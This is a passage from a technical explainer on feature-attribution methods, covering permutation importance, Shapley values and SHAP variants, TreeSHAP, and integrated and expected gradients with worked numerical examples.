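| x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | x₁ | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + 3x₃ | x₃ | 0 | −9 | 18 |
| −x₁ + x₂ | x₁ | −2 | −3 | 2 |

The second model misses the interaction, so the score of x₁ drops from 10 to 2 even though x₁ itself has not changed. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* warns that a feature that looks unimportant in a poor model could be highly predictive in a better one. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) study how far importance estimates are from the values for the best possible model. For flexible models, they trace the error mainly to excess risk, the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss. More test rows would not reduce excess risk.

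In the third model, raising x₃ by one unit raises every prediction by 3, but x₃ scores zero. The term 3x₃ is noise that adds 9 to the loss, and its shuffled version, 3x₃′, adds the same amount. In a finite test set, the score of such a feature scatters around zero, so slightly negative scores are normal.

Averaging the predictions first removes the noise term, and the loss falls by 9. The two variants therefore differ by more than a factor of two when the model is wrong, and the averaging variant is better at detecting a feature that makes predictions worse.

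The fourth model has the wrong sign for x₁, so shuffling x₁ improves the predictions. Fisher and colleagues describe the same situation, in which a model treats a feature and the outcome as positively correlated when they are negatively correlated. They note that such a model is usually suboptimal, because a model that ignores the feature would often do at least as well.

The last column is always twice the total effect variance of the fitted model. Like other measures based only on predictions, it can't distinguish a useful feature from an overfitted one, and the noise feature gets the highest score in the table.

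The score also depends on the loss, and the factor-of-two identity holds only for squared error. For classification, Breiman's original score counted only changes in the error rate, so a shuffle affects it only by changing the predicted class. According to SAS's software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler later rejected this loss as too volatile when there are many features. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability the model gives the true class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. If shuffling lowers the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class problem, the error rate doesn't change, but the margin falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

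### Training data or held-out data?

The noise column scores zero only on held-out data. On the training rows, an overfitted model uses the column to predict the outcomes, because it has learned which noise values go with which outcomes.

We can calculate the difference exactly for a linear model fitted by least squares. Let b be the model's coefficient for a feature and β the true coefficient. Hooker and Mentch show that on the training data, the average score over all shuffles is 2b² times the feature's variance. On fresh data with independent features, a formula from Fisher and colleagues gives an expected score of 2bβ times the variance. If the feature has variance 1 and no true effect (β = 0), but the fitted b is 0.5, the expected score is 0.5 on the training data and 0 on fresh data. The average training score can't be negative, even if b has the wrong sign.

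Molnar gives a more extreme example in *Feature Importance*. He trained a support vector machine, a flexible model, on 200 rows with 50 features unrelated to the outcome. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on test data. Shuffling a feature in the training data can remove some of the model's apparent accuracy and make the feature look important, but the model has no real accuracy to lose on the test data.

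*PFI*, a textbook chapter on the choice between training and held-out data, makes the usual case for the latter. The score is a difference in model error, and we shouldn't measure a model's error on the rows used to train it. Molnar, however, writes that he has no definite answer. Scores computed on training data do measure how much the model used each feature to fit that data.

Fisher and colleagues give a technical argument that separate data aren't always necessary. They prove that if the class of possible models is simple enough for the sample size, the score computed from a sample is close to its expected value for every model in the class at once, including the model chosen using that sample. This gives little reassurance for a large neural network or a deep forest, which can easily fit noise.

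Held-out data are the better default, since most people who read an importance score want to know which features help the model predict new cases. Computing the score on the training data as well helps detect overfitting. If a feature has a high score on the training data but a score near zero on held-out data, the model has probably overfitted to it.

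## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the features?

SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. It uses a rule from game theory to average what a feature adds to every possible group of the other features, and that average is the feature's share.

### Sharing a joint reward

Suppose Ann would earn 10 working alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 50. What each of them adds depends on who starts:

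| Order | Ann adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Ben | 10 | 40 |
| Ben, then Ann | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. They add up to 50 because the contributions in each order do.

With more players there are more orders, but many of them give the same contribution, since it only matters who came before a player and not in what sequence. Let v(S) be the reward that a group S earns, and let d be the number of players. The Shapley value of player i is

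φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of the d! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, joining nobody has weight 1/3, joining either one of the other players has weight 1/6, and joining both has weight 1/3. Each group size therefore has the same total weight.

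To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and let v(S) be the average prediction when we know only the values of the features in S. The features' shares then add up to the prediction minus the overall average prediction.

### Why this rule?

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole reward.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
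- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if we add two games together, each player's shares add up too.

The proof breaks a game into simple games, each of which pays a fixed amount if everyone in a certain group is present and nothing otherwise. Ann and Ben's game pays 10 if Ann is there, 20 if Ben is there, and 20 more if both are. In each simple game, players outside the group are null players and get nothing, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the payment. By linearity, each player's share of the whole game is the sum of their shares in the simple games, so Ann must get 10 + 10 and Ben 20 + 10. Every game can be broken up this way, so the four properties allow only one division.

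Other rules are possible if we give up one of the properties. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Banzhaf value, which gives every group the same weight and has all the properties except efficiency. If three people earn 12 only when all of them work together, the Shapley value gives each of them 4, while the Banzhaf value gives each of them 3 and leaves 3 over.

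Efficiency suits explanations because users expect the parts to add up to the prediction. Linearity is useful for a model that adds up many trees, since a program can explain each tree separately and add the results. But the four properties only determine how to divide the rewards once we have v, not what the model should predict when some features are missing. Versions of SHAP differ in how they define that prediction.

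### From games to models

An early method, Shapley regression values, trained a separate model for every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to individual predictions in 2010, avoided the retraining by keeping one model and filling in the removed features with values from training rows. They also noted that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its coefficient times its value minus its mean, with the subtraction done first.

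The name SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods all describe a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. Besides three based on Shapley values, these included LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the prediction, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee then claimed that only Shapley values combine three properties:

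- Local accuracy: the numbers add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group, its number doesn't fall.

They took the uniqueness result from a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, and wrongly argued that symmetry follows from consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam (van Batenburg, 2025), gives a counterexample that always adds the features in one fixed order. Suppose features A and B each add 1 alone and together add 3. If A is always added first, A gets 1 and B gets 2. This rule has all three properties but violates symmetry, because A and B are interchangeable and get different amounts. The Shapley value gives each of them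 1.5.

Van Batenburg also found that the printed formula for the Shapley values is wrong because it computes the weights from the group's size after the feature joins instead of before. In one of his examples, the shares add up to 1 when they should add up to 2. His corrected theorem restores symmetry as a fourth condition and limits symmetry and consistency to the features that are present. The correction matters for the argument that SHAP is the only reasonable choice, but it doesn't change the Shapley values themselves.

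### One name for two quantities

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction over inputs that share the explained input's values for the features in S. This is conditional removal. But conditional averages are hard to estimate, so they approximate v(S) by treating the features as independent, which gives marginal removal. They note that if the model is also linear, we can set the removed features to their means, which is baseline removal.

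Marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP are therefore different quantities, though both are called SHAP. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), KernelSHAP, the main algorithm from the 2017 paper, is defined using the conditional version but estimates the marginal one.

We can compute both exactly for the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. With two features there are only four groups:

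| Features known | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2ρ | 2ρ |
| x₁ | x₁ | (1 + ρ)x₁ + 2ρx₁² |
| x₂ | x₂ | (1 + ρ)x₂ + 2ρx₂² |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ |

The average prediction is 2ρ because x₁x₂ averages ρ. The marginal values for one known feature are the partial dependence functions from earlier. To get the conditional values, we use the average of x₂ among inputs with a given x₁, which is ρx₁.

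The feature x₁ comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half. Its marginal SHAP value is therefore

φ₁ = ½[v(x₁) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(x₂)]
= ½[x₁ − 2ρ] + ½[x₁ + 2x₁x₂]
= x₁ + x₁x₂ − ρ.

By symmetry, φ₂ = x₂ + x₁x₂ − ρ, and the two values add up to f − 2ρ, as they should. Liu and colleagues obtain the same φ₁ for the model x₁ + 2x₁x₂, which lacks the separate term x₂. That term doesn't affect φ₁ because it cancels when we subtract v(x₂) from v(both).

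The same calculation with the conditional values gives

φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ − ρ + (ρ/2)(x₁ − x₂) + ρ(x₁² − x₂²).

The extra terms vanish when ρ = 0, so the two versions agree for independent features. They can be far apart otherwise. Take x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 with ρ = 0.5. The prediction is 7 and the average is 1, which leaves 6 to divide:

| Version | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
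| Marginal | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 7 | 2.5 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

In the conditional version, knowing that x₁ is 2 leads us to expect x₂ to be 1, which happens to be its actual value. The average prediction is then 7, and learning x₂ afterwards doesn't change it. The better version depends on the purpose of the explanation, and researchers disagree about which to prefer.

### Estimating the shares by sampling

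With 30 features there are more than a billion groups, and each v(S) is an average over background rows, so for most models we have to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of the groups.

One way is to sample orders. For marginal SHAP, a program can do the following:

1. Draw a random background row and a random order of the features.
2. Replace the background row's values with those of the explained input, one feature at a time in that order.
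3. After each replacement, run the model and credit the change in the prediction to that feature.
4. Repeat many times and average each feature's credits.

The prediction rises from −1 at the background row (−1, 0) to 7 at the input (2, 1). If x₁ changes first, the prediction goes to 2 and then to 7, so x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 5. If x₂ changes first, the prediction drops to −2 before rising to 7, so x₂ gets −1 and x₁ gets 9. Averaging the two orders gives 6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Averaging over all background rows with ρ = 0.5 gives 3.5 and 2.5, as in the table above. One pass through 20 features takes 21 model calls, so 1,000 passes take 21,000.

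KernelSHAP uses a regression instead. It predicts v(S) from d columns of zeros and ones that record which features are in S, and the coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The regression must match v exactly for the empty group and for the full one. Every other group with s members has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of groups of that size. With ten features, a group of one has 70 times the weight of a group of five. Very small and very large groups show most clearly what a single feature does, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains.

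If the regression includes all the groups, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. We can check this for the input (2, 1). In the marginal version, knowing x₁ alone raises the average prediction by 1, and knowing x₂ alone doesn't change it. The two coefficients have to add up to 6, which leaves 5 to divide between them. Both groups have the same weight, so the squared error is smallest when the 5 is split equally, which gives coefficients of 3.5 and 2.5.

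The regression uses each evaluated group to help estimate every feature's share, whereas sampling orders uses each evaluation for at most two shares. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments, KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls than sampling orders to reach similar accuracy.

### Better estimators

KernelSHAP becomes more accurate if the program evaluates every sampled group together with its complement, the group of all the other features. Analysts did this for years without a general explanation of why it works. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) give one in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*: Shapley values depend only on the differences between v(S) and v of the complement. With two features, we can see it by rearranging the formula:

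φ₁ = ½[v(both) − v(none)] + ½[v(x₁) − v(x₂)].

Each bracket compares a group with its complement. Adding 100 to both v(x₁) and v(x₂) would change the game a great deal but leave both shares the same. Evaluating groups in complementary pairs lets the regression separate the differences, which affect the shares, from the sums, which do not.

A linear regression may still fit v poorly if the features interact. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds products of the zero-one columns, giving the regression a coefficient for each chosen interaction as well as for each feature. To estimate the Shapley values, it divides each interaction's coefficient equally among the features in it. These estimates also become exact once the sample includes all the groups.

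KernelSHAP with paired groups provably gives the same answer as PolySHAP with all pairwise interactions, without fitting them. PolySHAP can therefore improve on it only by including interactions of three or more features. In tests on 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 features, adding three-feature interactions gave the best results on several of the smaller tasks. With 60 or more features, there were too many triples to include, and the improvement was modest. A hundred features have 161,700 triples, and the computation needed for the regression grows with the square of the number of terms.

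*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* deals with this by introducing OddSHAP, which fits only the part of v that affects the shares and uses boosted trees to pick out the important interactions. With about 100 evaluated groups per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank among 11 methods across eight tasks. On the largest task, which had 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for an improved KernelSHAP and 2.7 for sampling orders. It was the most accurate method on all four tasks with at least 60 features, but on none of the smaller ones.

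All these methods choose the groups without regard to which features seem to matter. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results to guide the choice. It fits a statistical model of v that also estimates its own uncertainty, then evaluates the pair of groups that is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values the most. An earlier version could take hours or days to choose its groups, and ShapleyOG cuts that time by a factor of up to 1,634. It outperforms the non-adaptive methods at equal total computing time once a single evaluation takes about a tenth of a second. For faster models, it is still more efficient to evaluate more groups with a non-adaptive method.

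### TreeSHAP and its two versions

For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes Shapley values without sampling groups. It has two versions, and they use different definitions of v.

The path-dependent version uses Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows. It needs no background data, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes it as the most widely used version.

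As with partial dependence, the shortcut can give different results for two trees with the same predictions. Suppose a model predicts 1 if a loan applicant has both a job and savings, and 0 otherwise. Of ten training rows, four have both, four have neither, one has only a job and one has only savings. For an applicant with both, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.4, so SHAP divides 0.6 between the two features.

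Tree A splits on job first. If we know only that the applicant has a job, we follow the job branch, where four of the five rows have savings, so v(job) = 0.8. If we know only that the applicant has savings, we follow both branches at the first split, each with weight one half, so v(savings) = 0.5. Tree B splits on savings first, so the values are swapped, with v(job) = 0.5 and v(savings) = 0.8.

| Method | Share of job | Share of savings |
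|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In tree A, the 0.8 for the job is a conditional average, but the 0.5 for the savings is a marginal average. The path-dependent version mixes the two kinds of removal according to the order of the splits. Filom and colleagues give a more general example, in which this version ranks the features differently for two trees that compute the same function. They also show that it estimates neither marginal nor conditional SHAP, even with very large datasets.

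The marginal version of TreeSHAP compares the explained input with one background row at a time. Consider a leaf with value c. Some of the features on the path to it may fit only the explained input, and others only the background row. Let there be a of the former and b of the latter. A mixture of the two rows reaches the leaf only if it takes each of these features from the row that fits. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that the shares in this small game have a simple formula:

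- each of the a features gets c × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!
- each of the b features gets −c × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

The program adds these up over all leaves and averages over the background rows, so it doesn't need to list the groups of features. In the loan example, a background row with neither a job nor savings gives each feature ½. A row with only a job gives 1 to savings and 0 to the job, a row with only savings does the reverse, and a row with both gives 0 to each. The average for each feature over the ten rows is (4 × ½ + 1)/10 = 0.3.

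This version depends only on the model's predictions and the background data, but its running time grows with the number of background rows. When Liu and colleagues timed the methods on 8,000 rows, marginal TreeSHAP took 295 seconds, the path-dependent version took 0.09 seconds, and FastPD, which also gives the marginal values, took about a second. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to accept the path-dependent version's errors.

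### Inputs with hundreds of words

For a language model, the features are usually the words or tokens (pieces of words) in a text. Researchers commonly remove a word by replacing it with a mask marker, which is a form of baseline removal. The value v(S) can be the model's score for one class, or a measure of how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. A 500-word review has 2⁵⁰⁰ groups of words, and evaluating each one requires running a large model.

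Interactions are also common in language. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns a positive score into a negative one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that methods that assign one number to each word give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", which hides the double negative. Their method looks for interactions directly, assuming that only a few matter. It chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that each important interaction leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20.

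SPEX still needs around 20,000 model calls to find interactions of up to five features among 100. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It uses the fact that when an interaction among many features matters, interactions among subsets of those features usually matter too, a pattern that boosted trees learn well. The method masks random sets of words, trains the trees to predict the language model's output from the masks, and extracts the interactions from the trees. A formula then converts the interactions into Shapley values.

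Even so, the largest setting in the ProxySPEX experiments uses almost 37,000 masked versions of a 512-word text. The trees also only approximate the language model, so the Shapley values may remain wrong however many times the program calls the model. The *PolySHAP* paper reports that ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP with fewer than five evaluations per feature, and about equally accurate with more. It is therefore most useful for long inputs and models that take a lot of computation to run. OddSHAP uses ProxySPEX only to select interactions, then fits them in a regression that converges to the right values.

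Butler and colleagues also mention that SHAP values can do worse than a constant at predicting a language model's output on randomly masked text. This is a weaker criticism than it seems, because random masks remove about half of the words, and KernelSHAP's regression gives groups of that size very little weight. But it does mean that we can't reliably predict the model's output on a shortened text by adding up the SHAP values of the remaining words.

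Another approach is to train a second neural network to predict the Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* does this for models that answer questions about images, where the text and image together can have thousands of tokens. Training the second network takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each explanation is fast. The second network can make errors, especially on inputs unlike those in its training data.

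### From local values to a global ranking

Analysts usually rank features for a whole population by computing SHAP values for many inputs and averaging their absolute values or squares. The plain average is useless for this because it is zero for every feature when the background distribution is the population itself.

For conditional SHAP, the shares average to zero over the population because v(S) has the same average for every group S. For marginal SHAP, this follows from the result about complements. Keeping the features in S and redrawing the rest gives the same average prediction over the population as keeping the rest and redrawing S, so v has the same average for a group and its complement, and the average shares are zero.

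In the running example with ρ = 0, the SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂. Its mean absolute value is about 0.93 and its mean square is 2. Without the interaction, they would be 0.80 and 1. Squaring gives more weight to the rare inputs where both features are large, so the interaction raises the mean square much more than the mean absolute value.

The two averages can also rank features differently. Suppose one feature adds 1 to half of the predictions and subtracts 1 from the other half. A second feature adds 5 to a tenth of the predictions, subtracts 5 from another tenth, and has no effect on the rest. Both have a mean absolute value of 1, but their mean squares are 1 and 5. The mean absolute value doesn't distinguish a small effect on every prediction from a large effect on a few.

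Both averages lose the sign of the SHAP values, so we can't tell from a high score whether larger values of the feature raise or lower the prediction. They also hide how a feature's SHAP values depend on the other features. In the running example, x₁ = 1 has a SHAP value of 2 when x₂ is 1 and −1 when x₂ is −2. Plotting the individual SHAP values against x₁ would show this spread, and colouring the points by x₂ would show that it comes from x₂.

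## What do expected gradients compute, and when do they equal SHAP values?

Like SHAP, expected gradients gives each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, but it uses the model's slopes instead of removing features. A neural network can compute its slopes for all features at once, so the method is practical even with thousands of inputs. For some models, the results equal the marginal SHAP values.

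### Why one slope isn't enough

The gradient of a model at an input is the list of the model's slopes there, one for each feature. In a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients. In a neural network, they change from one input to the next, and a feature can have a slope of zero at a given input even though it strongly affects the prediction.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example in which the output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it gives the feature no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Flat regions like this are common because many units in a network level off.

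Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input b and moves in a straight line to the input x. It averages each feature's slope along the line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature moved:

IG_i(x, b) = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i at b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1.

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets the full credit of ½ × 2 = 1.

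For the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, take the baseline (−1, 0) and the input (2, 1):

| Point on the line | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| Average slope | 2 | 2 |
| Distance moved | 3 | 1 |
| Attribution | 6 | 2 |

The attributions add up to 8, which is the rise in the prediction from −1 to 7. They always add up to the change in the prediction, because each small step along the line changes the prediction by the sum, over the features, of slope times distance. Averaging the two orders for SHAP also gave 6 and 2 for this background row.

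Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 points along the line, while sampling one order of the features for SHAP takes about 10,000 model calls for a 100 × 100 pixel image.

### The baseline problem

For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, because the network's prediction for it is close to neutral. But x_i − b_i is then zero for every black pixel, so black pixels can never get credit. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, point out that features far from the baseline, which here are the bright pixels, may get too much credit simply because they are far from it.

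The choice of baseline can change the results considerably. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs. On a benchmark where higher is better, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

Being able to choose the baseline is sometimes useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a person whose loan application a model has rejected. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

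### Averaging over many baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. This gives expected gradients:

EG_i(x) = average over b and α of (x_i − b_i) × ∂f/∂x_i at b + α(x − b),

where b is a random background row and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A black pixel can now get credit as long as it isn't black in every background image.

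Computing a full set of integrated gradients for every background row would take a long time. Since the formula is a single average over b and α, a program can sample both together:

1. Draw a background row b and a number α.
2. Compute the gradient at b + α(x − b).
3. Multiply each feature's slope by x_i − b_i.
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

For example, the row (−1, 0) with α = 0.25 gives the point (−0.25, 0.25), where the slopes are 1.5 and 0.5. The credits are 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to 5 instead of 8. The credits from individual draws are correct only on average, so comparing the final sum with the difference in predictions is a quick check on whether there were enough draws.

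Expected gradients is also called Gradient SHAP. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) warns that a broad background changes what the method explains. An analyst who wants to know why a forecast differs from an earlier one should use only the earlier inputs as the background. With more rows, the attributions explain the gap between the new forecast and an average forecast.

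### Which properties hold?

Like Shapley values, expected gradients satisfies the null player, linearity and efficiency properties. Efficiency means that its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background. Expected gradients also gives the same attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input.

Lundstrom and colleagues show that expected gradients give equal attributions to two features with equal values and the same role in the model if the features are also interchangeable in the background. Symmetry needs this extra condition because attributions depend on the background. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 1), background means of 0 and 0.5 would give attributions of 1 and 0.5.

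Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only methods that add up slopes along paths have the single-baseline versions of the four properties besides symmetry. They relied on a cost-sharing theorem from economics, which assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neural networks don't meet these assumptions, and they disprove the claim with a path that doubles back on itself. They repair it by also requiring that no feature get a negative attribution if the model never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input.

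Even the repaired theorem allows averages over several paths. SHAP with a single baseline is one such average, since it uses paths that change one feature at a time. The properties therefore give no reason to prefer either expected gradients or marginal SHAP over the other.

### The original evidence

Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 metrics. For each metric, they kept or removed the features that an explanation ranked highest, filled in the missing values in one of three ways, and measured the effect on the model. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the 18, mostly by small margins. On a typical metric, the scores were 3.73 for expected gradients, 3.67 for integrated gradients, 0.10 for the plain gradient and 0.03 for a random ranking. Most of the improvement over the plain gradient therefore came from following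 a path, and averaging over baselines added only a little.

They report a p-value of 0.00007, calculated as if the 18 metrics were independent trials. But the metrics are variations on one test using the same kind of data, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 18 independent trials.

Expected gradients were developed mainly so that attributions could be used during training, by adding a penalty to the loss when the attributions look wrong. Earlier researchers had tried this with integrated gradients, which made training up to 30 times slower. With expected gradients, one draw per training row is enough because the errors average out over many training steps.

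In one experiment, Erion and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. On very noisy images, these networks were more than twice as accurate as ordinary ones, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. They had allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10% when choosing the strength of the penalty. When they limited the loss to 1%, the networks were only modestly more robust to noise.

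Two medical experiments improved accuracy on ordinary test data:

- To predict ten-year survival from only 100 training patients, they used a penalty that concentrates the attributions on a few features. Over 200 repetitions, this gave more accurate predictions than standard ways of making a network rely on few features.
- To predict how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, they encouraged similar attributions for genes that are known to interact. Predictions improved, but not when they replaced the gene network with a random one, so the improvement came from the biological information.

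In the drug experiment, a network trained with the same penalty on plain gradients did not perform significantly better than an ordinary network. These results are good evidence that expected gradients is useful for training, but only indirect evidence that it explains individual predictions well, because a penalty can improve a model even if the attributions are rough.

### Later work on baselines

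Averaging over the data is now one of many ways to deal with the baseline problem. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) avoids choosing a baseline input. The method gradually changes the image so that the network comes close to giving every class the same probability, and adds up the slopes along the way. Martino and Tschiatschek compared it with ten earlier methods, including expected gradients, on six image networks. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six on a score for how well the sizes of the attributions match changes in the network's confidence.

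BlurIG, which follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one, was the best of the ten earlier methods on simpler scores that mainly test the ranking of the pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the test may favour BlurIG because the test also blurs parts of the image. Naming a best baseline is therefore hard without first agreeing on how to measure quality.

Changing the path can also make the baseline matter less. The method in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* adds coarse structure before fine detail, and its scores for the three baselines differ by 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the straight-line path.

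For medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a realistic altered version of each input as its baseline. Averaging over several such versions is also a form of expected gradients. But the attributions explain how the prediction differs from those for similar cases, not from the population average, so we shouldn't expect them to match SHAP values computed with an ordinary background.

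### Dividing features into small steps

Integrated gradients is also a kind of Shapley value. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to players who can contribute in any amount, such as customers who each order some quantity of a product. Sarpong and Commey note that integrated gradients has the same formula as this extension, which is called the Aumann-Shapley value.

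Shapley values can be connected to integrated gradients by dividing each feature's move from the baseline to the input into m equal steps, treating each step as a separate player, and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. With m = 1, this gives the ordinary Shapley value with baseline removal. With a large m, a random order mixes the features' steps, so when half of all the steps are done, about half of each feature's steps are done too. As Sundararajan and Najmi explain, nearly every order then stays close to the straight line from baseline to input, and the result approaches integrated gradients.

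Here is the share of x₁ in two models when both features move from 0 to 1:

| Steps per feature | Share of x₁ in x₁x₂ | Share of x₁ in x₁x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.335 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 0.500 | 0.333 |

In a random order, each step of x₁ is equally likely to come after any number of x₂'s m steps, from 0 to m. So when x₁ takes a step, x₂ is ½ on average, whatever m is. But the average of x₂² falls from ½ when m = 1 towards ⅓ as m grows. The number of steps therefore affects the result for the second model but not the first.

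### When the two methods agree

A model is multilinear if no term contains a feature to a power higher than one. The running example is multilinear, and so is x₁x₂x₃, but x₁x₂² is not. For multilinear models, expected gradients equal marginal SHAP values computed with the same background.

1. Start with one baseline b. Let z_i be the fraction of the way that feature i has moved, so that its value is b_i + z_i(x_i − b_i). If we substitute this into the model and multiply out, we get a constant plus terms of the form c × (the product of z_i over some group T of features).
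2. SHAP sets each z_i to 0 or 1. A term then pays c if every feature in T is present and nothing otherwise. This is one of the simple games from the previous section, so each feature in T gets c/|T|, where |T| is the number of features in the group.
3. Integrated gradients moves every z_i from 0 to 1 together, and a feature's attribution is the average slope with respect to its z_i. When every z_i equals α, the term's slope is c × α^(|T|−1). The average over α is c/|T|, the same as in SHAP.
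4. Adding up the terms gives equal attributions for each baseline. Averaging over the background gives expected gradients on one side and marginal SHAP on the other.

For the baseline (−1, 0) and the input (2, 1), the running example expands to −1 + 3z₁ − z₂ + 6z₁z₂. Both methods split the interaction term's coefficient, 6, equally between the two features, so x₁ gets 3 + 3 = 6 and x₂ gets −1 + 3 = 2.

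For a general baseline b, the attribution to x₁ is (x₁ − b₁)(1 + x₂ + b₂). The background means are zero and b₁b₂ averages ρ, so the average attribution is x₁ + x₁x₂ − ρ, which is the marginal SHAP value we found earlier. At (2, 1) with ρ = 0.5, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 3.5 and 2.5. The conditional SHAP values were 5.25 and 0.75, so expected gradients doesn't estimate conditional SHAP when features are correlated.

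Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved the result for a single baseline in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, six years before the papers on SHAP and integrated gradients. They also showed that the result still holds if we add any smooth function of a single feature, such as x₁³, because both methods attribute its whole change to that feature. For any other smooth model, the two methods disagree for some choice of input and baseline, although averaging over a background can cancel the differences at particular inputs.

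### When they disagree

If a model is f = x₁x₂² and its features are independent standard normal variables, its prediction at (1, 1) is 1 and its average prediction is 0.

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 1 | 0 |
| Expected gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The SHAP value of x₂ is zero because x₂² is 1 at this point, which is also its average over the population. Knowing x₂ therefore doesn't change the average prediction, whether or not we know x₁.

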